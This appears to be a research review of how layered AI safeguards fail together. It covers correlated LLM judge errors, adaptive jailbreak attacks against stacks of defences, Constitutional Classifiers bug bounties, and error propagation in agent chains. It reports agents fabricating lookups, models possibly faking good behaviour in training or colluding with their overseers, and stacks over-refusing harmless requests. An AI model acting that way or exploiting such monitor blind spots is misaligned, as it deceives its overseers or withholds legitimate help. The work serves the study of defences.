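Suppose that 20% of dangerous actions are hard to recognise. Two judges each miss half of the hard ones, independently and at random, and none of the rest. Each judge therefore misses 10% of all dangerous actions, and multiplying their miss rates suggests that 1% will get past both. But a quarter of the hard ones get past both, which is 5% of the total. These figures are very close to those for Haiku and Opus, although the judges in this example share no flaw.

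In general, let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. The chance that two versions both fail on a random input is then

(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the rate of shared failures would be the square of the mean, and the variance is the amount added to that. In the example, the mean is 10%, so the rate would be 1% if failures were independent, and the variance of 0.04 adds 4 percentage points. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They also pointed out that a low failure rate is not evidence of independence, since versions that rarely fail may still fail on the same few inputs.

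In a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average once in 5,000 inputs, a few inputs defeat up to 10% of the programs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among 5 of them would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but it takes 17 because they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

If an input defeats more than half of all programs, enlarging the voting panel makes the majority more likely to be wrong. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, 7 programs did better than any larger number. Gates in series avoid this problem, because an extra gate cannot let through an input that another has stopped.

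Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe an extension of the theory to versions that teams build by different methods. An input may then be hard for one method and easy for another. The probability that both versions fail differs from the independent prediction by the covariance of the two difficulties, which can be zero or negative. So two components that tend to fail on different inputs may fail together only as often as independent ones, or less often.

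This may explain Yang's results. A pattern matcher misses any command that nobody wrote a pattern for, even if the danger would be obvious to a reader. A language model may still catch it. In that collection, the judges caught every additional command that the cloud pack later caught. Two language models are more likely to misjudge the same commands than a language model and a pattern matcher are.

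Yang estimated how much of the overlap between judges' errors comes from hard cases, using the other gates' errors to gauge each action's difficulty. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which gates were used and how referrals were counted. The rest might reflect a weakness the judges share, or difficulty the estimate missed. Yang also checked whether disguises, such as encoded commands, caused the shared errors. Disguised actions got past both judges less often than other actions did, though this comparison involved very few joint misses.

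### Language models make many of the same mistakes

Larger comparisons of language models also find that their errors overlap a great deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

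Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but models from different companies could also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Unlike φ, their measure leaves out every question that either model got right, so it does not show how often two models fail together. The measure matters most for votes, and for gates that check an answer by working it out themselves. Such a gate will approve a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers to mark those of other models. The judging model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

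More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for whether the models came from the same company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They compared only models from different developers, and their measure of similarity corrects for how often two accurate models agree because both are right. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain why better models make more similar errors.

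Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

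Both studies used models from before mid-2025, and the trend may not continue in newer ones. But Yang's more recent judges still missed many of the same actions, even when they came from different companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this overlap does to a panel. Nine model judges had an average pairwise φ of 0.39 between their errors. A standard formula from survey statistics converts a panel of k correlated judges into a number of independent votes:

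k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

By this measure, the nine judges together are worth 2.18 independent votes. If more judges were added with the same correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. In about half of these cases, the judges reported a contradiction that was not there.

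Kohli's effective votes and Yang's multiplication-equivalent layers are not interchangeable, because the first measure applies to a panel whose opinions are combined, for instance by averaging, and the second to stacked checks that must all miss a bad item before it gets through.

### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai raise the same issue about the methods that developers use to make a model safe in the first place. They consider seven real or proposed techniques and ask which of seven conditions could defeat each one. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training:

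- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model gives the ratings, guided by written principles
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.

Dung and Mai judge that five conditions could defeat all three techniques. AI capabilities might advance too far or too suddenly. A model might learn to fake good behaviour early in its training. Training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, might make it misbehave much more widely. Judging work might be no easier than doing it. Or a model might apply its safety training badly in new situations. The two techniques that rely on other AI systems for feedback could also fail if those systems colluded with the model.

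Other combinations share fewer weaknesses. Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, while representation engineering directly alters a model's internal activity. Dung and Mai list only one of the seven conditions, bad generalisation from safety training, as a clear threat to both techniques.

Dung and Mai's analysis is relevant to pipelines because a worker and a gate may run on the same model, or on models with the same kind of training. Instructing the gate to check strictly would not necessarily remove a weakness left by training. However, Dung and Mai rely on argument and describe their work as exploratory. Two techniques that could fail under the same condition will not necessarily fail at the same time, and nobody has measured a φ for them.

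They recommend that researchers often choose a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the other techniques. Yang's experiment with the cloud rules supports this advice in a much narrower setting.

### What a correlated gate is still worth

A second gate can still help. Knight and Leveson's experiment became a common argument against N-version programming, particularly in the United States, but Littlewood and colleagues consider this argument incomplete. Knight and Leveson also calculated how reliable every possible group of three programs would be under a majority vote, and on average the groups were ten times more reliable than single programs. In another experiment, with professional programmers, adding a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures.

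Adding a second gate helped even with Yang's most correlated gates. Haiku caught 30 of the 59 dangerous actions that Opus missed. On the 379 actions that should be allowed, it added at most 18 false alarms to the 16 that Opus raised alone. Multiplying the miss rates would have predicted that Haiku would catch 53 of the 59, but catching 30 may well justify a second model call.

Adding more judges of the same kind may help much less. In the earlier example, where every judge misses a random half of the hard cases, each new judge would halve the number of dangerous actions that get through. But Yang's third Claude judge, Sonnet, reduced that number only from 29 to 26. Some actions apparently get past all three models almost every time, and a fourth similar model would probably miss most of them too.

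Average benefits are also a poor guide to how a particular system will perform. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, some groups of three programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Littlewood and colleagues therefore argue that engineers have to measure the reliability of the combined system, because they cannot infer it from the reliability of the parts.

This takes a lot of data when the gates are good. Opus and the rules both missed 7 of Yang's 560 cases, which is compatible with a true joint miss rate anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. For safety systems such as nuclear reactor shutdown systems, Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a single failure to show, with 99% confidence, that the system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. That is about eight times as many cases as Yang used, and the cases would have to be a realistic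 sample of the bad items the gate will receive in use.

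## How layered safeguards hold up against an attacker who adapts

Nobody had adapted the actions in Yang's test to get past the rules or the judges, so the miss rates apply to a fixed set of cases. A gate that misses 1% of a representative sample may miss most of what an adaptive attacker sends, because the attacker looks for the cases it misses. An attacker who finds a working jailbreak can also reuse and share it, whereas if the researcher in the leaflet pipeline misreads a table, the mistake affects one leaflet.

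The theory of why separately built programs fail together assumes a fixed, though possibly unknown, population of inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that an attacker chooses the inputs and can exploit whatever the safeguards have in common. They attacked a stack of seven jailbreak defences to find out how much the defences' failures overlap, and whether testing each one separately predicts how well the stack works.

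### Three meanings of failing together

To find out whether a filter and a guard model fail together, a company could let an attacker work on each one separately and record which harmful requests get answered. If the same requests get past both, the two defences have what Alotaibi and Ahmed call behaviour-level co-vulnerability. But the attacker writes a different prompt for each defence, so this test does not show whether any single prompt would get past both.

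The company could instead give both defences the same prompts and count how many get past both. This count measures prompt-level co-failure, which the formula for the joint miss rate of two gates describes. Or the company could connect the defences as it plans to use them and let the attacker target the whole system. The attack success rate that remains is the assembled stack's residual, which is the risk the company faces.

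None of these quantities predicts the others. If each defence fails only on prompts that the other would have stopped, co-vulnerability is high and co-failure is low. The residual may be lower than the separate tests suggest, because one prompt has to get past every defence at once, or higher, because some defences change the prompt or the reply before it reaches the next one.

### Seven safeguards around two small models

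Alotaibi and Ahmed protected two open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat, which are very small and old by 2026 standards. Most of the results below are for Vicuna, which refuses relatively little. The researchers chose it as the main target because they could not compare the failures of defences that never failed. The stack contained:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the protected model finds improbable
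- an anomaly test, which looks for unusual fragments of text without using a model
- two probes, which are simple classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer
- a guard model, a separate language model trained to judge prompts and replies against a safety policy
- a refusal prompt, which is an instruction that encourages the protected model to refuse
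- an aggregator, which runs several slightly altered copies of each prompt and returns a reply that reflects the majority.

In the full stack, any safeguard that can block requests can do so on its own. The attacker knew which defences it faced and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests taken from a public benchmark. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each attack three times, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard. An automated grader decided whether each reply was harmful. If it declined to judge, a second grader decided.

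The table shows the attack success rate for each safeguard on Vicuna under two attacks. The last column shows how many of 100 harmless requests went unanswered, whether the safeguard blocked them or the model refused.

| Safeguard | First attack | Second attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
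| Anomaly test | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Under the first attack, five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference. The aggregator helped a little and the guard model helped a lot.

Some of the safeguards that failed had done well in easier tests. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the prompts that the attacker had adapted to it. The likelihood filter stopped every prompt from another type of attack, but none from this one.

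### Requests that get past several defences

Alotaibi and Ahmed first measured how similar the results would be without a safeguard. They ran the first attack three times on the unprotected model and calculated φ, the correlation measure from Yang's test, for each pair of runs. φ averaged 0.620 and ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. The attack tends to succeed on the same requests each time, so two useless safeguards would also appear to share most of their weaknesses.

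For the 15 pairs of safeguards that do not include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs exceeded 0.620 by at most 0.026, well within the variation between runs. For pairs that included the guard model, φ was between 0.014 and 0.110, mainly because so little got past the guard that there were few failures to compare.

Most of the overlap reflects differences among the requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often the unprotected model answered each request, the average φ among the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect in separately written programs, which tend to fail together on hard inputs.

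The safeguards are not independent, but the experiment found no evidence that this is because they work in similar ways. It could easily have missed a moderate effect, since the uncertainty interval for a typical pair was 0.34 wide. One of the researchers checked 618 of the replies by hand and often disagreed with the grader, but the hand labels led to the same conclusion about the pairs.

### The same prompts for every defence

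To measure whether safeguards fail on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave each one the same 800 adapted prompts. The guard model blocked 786, the middle probe 30, the anomaly test 7, and the likelihood filter and early probe none. Because the last two returned the unprotected model's replies to every prompt, their failures matched exactly (φ = 1.000). Without the unprotected model's results for comparison, this match would have looked like a shared blind spot.

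Counting blocked prompts can also overstate a safeguard's benefit. In the same test on Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so the results with the probe had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model.

### The assembled stack

With all seven safeguards in place, the first attack succeeded on 2.3% of attempts, compared with 3.0% with the guard model alone. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore removed the guard model and attacked the other six together.

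The best of the six safeguards, the aggregator, let through 65% of requests by itself, and all six together let through 57%. Multiplying the six separate attack success rates gives a prediction of 14%, although this counts the model's own refusals six times. Counting only the requests that got past all six in separate tests gives 47%. Four pairs of safeguards did even less well, since none stopped more requests than its stronger member did alone.

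Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the safeguards. Random variation between attack runs may explain part of it. Each run succeeds on a slightly different set of requests, so counting only those that succeed in every run lowers the total even if the safeguards do nothing. If two runs on the unprotected model each succeeded on 74% of requests, with a correlation (φ) of 0.620 between them, both would succeed on only about 67%. The gaps for the four pairs were also about 7 points. Whatever the cause, in all five comparisons with enough failures to show a difference, combining the results of separate tests made the stack look safer than it was.

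McKenzie and colleagues, whose 2026 work Alotaibi and Ahmed cite, defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages one after another.

### A second attack changes the ranking

The second attack used a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first. It succeeded less often against the unprotected model and six of the seven safeguards. Against the guard model, the first attack succeeded 3% of the time and the second 19%, an increase that the smaller number of prompts cannot explain.

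The guard model showed little benefit against the second attack, because that attack succeeded only 22% of the time even with no safeguard. The refusal prompt, which had made no difference to the first attack, was the most effective safeguard against the second. A company that had tested only the first attack would probably have kept the guard model and dropped the refusal prompt.

The finding about shared weaknesses was the same under the second attack. Two runs of that attack on the unprotected model had an average φ of 0.296, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher φ.

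### Harmless requests that the stack refuses

The full stack refused 83 of the 100 harmless requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards separately, 60 of those 100 requests were refused by at least one safeguard. The full stack refused all 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The refusal prompt and the aggregator both change what the model generates, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

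As in Yang's test, the safeguards' false alarms overlapped. When the seven safeguards ran separately, the total was 60 refusals, rather than the 81 expected if they had refused requests independently. Combining them into a stack eliminated that advantage.

For this model and the first attack, adding six safeguards to the guard model lowered the attack success rate by less than one percentage point but raised refusals of harmless requests from 26% to 83%.

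These refusal rates would be lower on ordinary traffic, because the benchmark's harmless requests are counterparts of its harmful ones and many are borderline. The stack did even worse on OR-Bench, a collection that tests for unnecessary refusals, where it refused 398 of 400 requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the thresholds of the filter, the anomaly test and the probes to block about 1% of general instructions, but the middle probe still blocked 26% of the first benchmark's harmless requests.

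### The stack on a more cautious model

Llama-2 refuses much more readily than Vicuna. The first attack succeeded in about 15% of attempts against the unprotected model, 1.3% with the guard model, and none of 300 with the full stack. The six safeguards without the guard model let through 6.3%, rather than the 1.3% expected from the separate tests. The full stack also refused every harmless request in both collections, though the unprotected model had already refused 50% of one and 88% of the other.

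The attack succeeded too rarely on Llama-2 to compare pairs usefully. On the unprotected model, the correlation between runs (φ) varied from 0.171 to 0.504. In general, the method provides the least information about the safeguards that work best, because few attacks succeed against them.

The experiment covers only single-message jailbreaks, not long conversations or prompt injection. Its attacker could also use the protected model's internal probabilities, which users of a commercial product usually cannot see. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to how well safeguards protect a current commercial product.

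### Checking agents and fixed attacks

Earlier work with fixed attacks produced more encouraging results. In *AutoDefense*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024) used agents to check GPT-3.5's answers before the user saw them. One checking agent reduced the attack success rate from 55.7% to 9.4%. A team of three reduced it only slightly further, to 8.0%, and took about 7 seconds per answer, compared with 2.8 for the single agent.

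Two of the three agents analysed the answer and passed on their notes, and only the third made the decision. An extra agent could therefore turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

Zeng and colleagues tested nine models as checkers. Using three agents instead of one lowered the attack success rate for four models and raised it for the other five. For seven of the nine, attack success and false alarms moved in opposite directions. With LLaMA-2-7B as the checker, for example, attack success fell from 10.9% to 3.1%, but false alarms rose from 17% to 37%. With GPT-3.5, attack success rose from 7.4% to 14%, and false alarms fell from 4.4% to 1%. In most cases, the extra agents made the verdicts stricter or more lenient without reducing both kinds of error.

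Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 as the checker and also found that adding agents made the checker more lenient. On the original attack, one agent passed 5 of 190 harmful answers, two passed 36, and three passed 41. Going from one agent to three also reduced the number of good answers blocked from 27 of 200 to 2. On a different attack, the number of harmful answers passed rose from 6 of 215 to 139.

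Wit and Pang suggest that dividing the analysis may lead the agents to overlook the whole. Their counts of harmful answers rely on GPT-4.1's judgments, some of which are debatable. For instance, GPT-4.1 classified a list of programming languages often used for malware as harmful, while the checking agents classified it as ordinary factual information.

### Classifiers built for real products

The strongest evidence that gates can work comes from classifiers trained to block a narrow range of dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote rules about what to allow and block, and a language model used the rules to generate training examples for two classifiers. One checks each prompt, and the other checks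 the reply as Claude writes it.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in a field. The participants knew how the system was built and received some feedback on their attacks. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, none of them got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten test questions.

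Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the prompts against different versions of the system. The attack success rate was 14% with safety training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The second classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the first. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

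A revised version was much more practical. Anthropic reports that it reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests, while refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and adding 23.7% to computing costs. Those tests included techniques absent from the training data, but the attacks did not adapt to the classifiers' responses. Participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

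*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with three successors. People again tried to break each system, this time with eight test questions. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it produced substantially detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
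| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Replacing two classifiers with one roughly halved the rate of serious jailbreaks. The single classifier reads each reply together with its prompt, so it can catch harmful replies that look harmless on their own. The new system also used a larger model to check replies, which may account for some of the improvement.

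The last two systems are cascades, in which the first stage passes most exchanges and sends only suspicious ones to the second. The second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses, because those exchanges never reach it. Developers therefore set the first stage to flag exchanges very readily. In the final system, the first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the system refused only 0.05% of traffic. Here the second stage mainly lowers costs and prevents unnecessary refusals.

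Cunningham and colleagues also found that a probe and an external classifier complement each other. On about 7,000 stored exchanges, their scores were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, and the combination stopped more attacks. This fits Yang's finding that gates of different kinds overlap less. However, the researchers weighted each combination using the same exchanges they tested it on, and nobody adapted attacks to the probe. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle probe, a simpler one on a much smaller model, had done well until the attacker adapted to it.

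Adaptive attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak and no universal one. This is good evidence that the system is robust, but weaker evidence that it is better than its predecessors. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four serious jailbreaks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The attackers' skill also matters. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, using automated tools and considerable effort.

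The 0.05% refusal rate covers all traffic to a general assistant, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, so it is not comparable with the 83% for Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. Sharma and colleagues found that the downside of their classifiers was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% reduction from the 2025 system's 0.38%, but the older design in the table refused only 0.073%, so much of the reduction probably came from better training and thresholds, not from the new architecture. Anthropic says the final design needs about 1% more computation.

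### Claude Fable 5

In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. According to SC Media, automated attacks on simple offensive hacking tasks succeeded against it 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. In a public bug bounty, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks that worked only for particular tasks and no universal one.

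Even so, a jailbreak of Fable 5 soon led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is for one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier will handle an attack designed to avoid it.

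False alarms also remained a problem. At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. According to the model's system card, the system passes requests flagged by the cybersecurity classifiers to Opus 4.8. The user still gets help from a less capable model, so a false alarm does less harm than an outright refusal would. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change in August that reduced such switches for biology questions by about 85%. Everyday questions about health and education benefited most.

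## How an error changes as it moves down a chain, and where a check still catches it

In a chain of agents, a check can inspect each agent's output for errors before the next agent uses it. Where the check goes matters if errors become harder to recognise as agents rework them.

### One false figure in four steps

Suppose a company's annual filing lists costs of $50 million last year and $48 million this year. A research agent miscopies this year's figure as $58 million, and three more agents build on it.

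Anyone with the filing can find the mistake by comparing the researcher's note with it. But the error is already harder to notice from the note alone, because the note leaves out the rest of the table, where the individual costs add up to $48 million.

An analyst summarising the notes writes that costs rose by 16%, when they fell by 4%. The filing does not contain the 16% figure, but that is not suspicious, because filings leave many growth rates for the reader to calculate. A checker now has to work out which two numbers the analyst used, look up both and repeat the calculation.

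A writer takes the rise as a sign that supply problems have pushed up costs. The text no longer includes the number, and the invented explanation makes the rise more believable.

Finally, an adviser recommends postponing a new factory. The recommendation does not mention costs, and it might be sensible for other reasons. To find the error, a checker would have to trace the recommendation back through three other agents' work.

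The filing doesn't change, so a checker who has it can always start again from it. But each step adds to the work that checker must redo, and a checker who sees only the latest text has less evidence to check it against.

Agents also drop much of what they read. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) examined logs of research agents, including 550 searches that returned a single result. The agent's next turn referred to that result only 57% of the time. Some of the dropped results were presumably irrelevant, and the figure covers search results rather than messages between agents. If agents drop material from each other's messages at a similar rate, a chain will often lose the detail that would have exposed an error, though it will lose some errors too.

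### Planting errors in a financial pipeline

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied a chain of four agents that wrote reports from company filings. A researcher extracted figures from the filing, which no other agent saw. An analyst then calculated changes and ratios, a writer produced a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked the narrative for consistency.

After the researcher finished, software inserted 346 errors into its notes for 140 questions, two or three per question. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

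Two checkers then looked for the planted errors in each agent's output. One was GPT-4o, which did not have the filing and could judge only whether a claim looked suspicious. The other was ordinary number-matching software that had the correct answers, the relevant evidence from the filing and the researcher's original notes.

| Output checked | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by number matcher | Flagged by either |
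|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations, and fell again when the writer turned those calculations into prose. The reviewer made little difference to detection.

The matcher still flagged two thirds of the errors in the final report, so Singh and Pawar overstate their results when they conclude that the chain destroys the information needed to check the original claim. Some of the errors it missed may no longer have been in the report. In a later experiment with a different model and no checks, about a third of the planted values had disappeared by the time the writer finished.

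Singh and Pawar also asked four other models to look for the errors in the researcher's notes, again without the filing. The best, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 87.0%, and the weakest, Llama-3-70B, caught 51.4%. Altered dollar amounts were generally harder to spot than altered percentages, because a somewhat higher or lower cost is still plausible for a large company. A more capable model might catch more errors, but no model can tell from the notes alone which of two plausible figures is in the filing.

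### Checks at the end and checks between agents

The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents. It compared a chain with no check, a chain with a number matcher after the reviewer, and a chain with the matcher at each of the three handoffs. Singh and Pawar call all the checks "gates", but the matchers between agents marked wrong figures and sent corrections to the next agent, so they worked more like reviewers.

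An error "survived" if the planted value, to within 2%, was still in the final report.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Consistency score (out of 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The end check had almost no way to reduce error survival, because it flagged errors after the last agent had finished, and nothing then corrected or stopped the report. The difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is probably chance variation between runs. Besides timing, the experiment varied whether the check led to corrections, although Singh and Pawar present it as a test of timing alone. An end check that could block reports would have kept some wrong ones from leaving the pipeline, although the work on them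 would have been wasted.

The checks between agents helped a great deal, and only 1 of their 266 flags was a false alarm. In 87 cases, though, the next agent dropped the wrong figure without using the right one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for the lower consistency score. That score is not very informative, because it differed by 0.28 between the first two versions even though no check had altered either set of reports. The scoring model also had no access to the correct figures, so it could not reward accuracy.

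The survival rate can also miscount errors. If the writer drops the $58 million figure but keeps the claim that costs rose sharply, the error counts as gone. A report that mentions a false figure to correct it could count as wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study of trip-planning agents, where a judge marked agents down for reporting other agents' mistakes.

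### The four-state model

Singh and Pawar describe an error as passing through four states: a raw fact, a derived figure, part of a narrative, and finally "invisible" in the approved report. They treat this as a Markov process, in which the chance of reaching the next state depends only on the current one. The escape probability at each handoff is the share of planted errors that the matcher there did not flag.

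| Handoff | Flagged | Escape probability |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Analyst to writer | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Writer to reviewer | 10.7% | 89.3% |

Suppose 1,000 sets of notes each contain a false figure like the $58 million. According to the model, the first check misses 246 of them, the second misses 119 of those (48.3%), and the third misses 106 of those (89.3%). The predicted chance that an error gets past all three checks is therefore 10.6%, the product of the three miss rates.

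Measured survival was higher, at 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to changes of format, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B", which the matcher could miss. A larger problem for the model is that 23.1% of the errors got past all three checks, more than twice the predicted share. The first check missed 85 errors, and the other two caught only about 5 of those. An error that escaped the first check thus had a 94% chance of escaping the other two, compared with the model's prediction of 43%. All three checks used the same matcher and missed many of the same errors, as Yang's similar judges did.

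The rise in escape probability from 24.6% to 89.3% also exaggerates how much harder the errors became to recognise, because it counts errors that had already disappeared from the text. Only about a quarter of the planted values were still there when the third check ran. Assuming that each check flagged only planted values that were still in the text, the first caught 78% of them, the second 74% and the third 43%.

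The experiment's design also favoured the first check. Every planted error entered the chain before that check, so the experiment didn't test it on mistakes by the analyst or the writer.

### How far the result applies outside finance

Singh and Pawar expect the same effect in medical summaries, legal briefs and research reports, though with different escape probabilities. They tested only finance, where software can compare one number with another.

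*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that longer chains of translation distorted text more, although stricter prompts and less random output reduced the distortion. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in multi-agent systems, found that early mistakes were especially hard to trace because their effects often appeared only later.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines errors that nobody planted, and its results are more mixed. In 71 of 95 failed runs, the first thing to go wrong was a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a page showed, so later steps often built on bad material. In 10 runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different question, so the agents that answered never saw the real one. But 42% of the faults were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting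 a lookup that never happened, and 11% were misread or dropped observations. A number matcher might catch some of the fabrications and misreadings, but not most of the bad decisions.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors usually shrank along the chain. They had two or three models write, one after another, about ten familiar topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original prompt and all earlier answers. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. From one model to the next, 35.2% of the tracked claims changed from wrong to right, and 7.3% became worse.

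Part of that fall reflects which model was in each position. The published averages for each model match those for each position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always came first in these runs and Llama-3-70B always came third. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 (lower is better). GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 as the first agent, so the earlier answers probably helped it when it came last. However, factual accuracy fell slightly in the main runs, from 0.789 to 0.769, and later agents sometimes deleted or distorted correct claims. A single agent with retrieved documents was more accurate than the chain.

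The two studies differ in what the later agents could use to correct a mistake. A model can correct a false statement about photosynthesis from its own knowledge, but it usually cannot work out a company's true costs from a false figure. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) tested this directly by damaging messages between stages, and found that recovery depended on whether a later stage could work out the missing fact again. Singh and Pawar's results therefore apply best to chains whose facts come from a document that only the first agent reads.

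### Estimating risk from the messages

Another way to find errors is to look at how agents responded to one another. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) trained a model called IE-Prop on past runs in which they had marked each agent's answer as right or wrong. After a run has finished, the model estimates how likely each agent is to be wrong.

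For every message, IE-Prop estimates one effect on the receiver's risk if the sender was right and another if the sender was wrong. This lets it represent a receiver that corrects a wrong message as well as one that accepts it. In a new run, nobody knows whether the sender was right, so IE-Prop weights the two effects by the sender's estimated risk, r:

risk = σ(b + (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁)

Here b is the evidence from the receiver alone, such as how uncertain its answer appears. δ₀ is the effect of a correct sender, and δ₁ is the effect of an incorrect one. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability.

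For example, suppose b is −1, δ₀ is −0.5 and δ₁ is 1.5. The receiver's risk is 18% if the sender was certainly right and 62% if it was certainly wrong. If the sender's own risk is 20%, the receiver's is 25%. That 25% becomes r for the next agent, so the same calculation can estimate the risk at each step down the chain.

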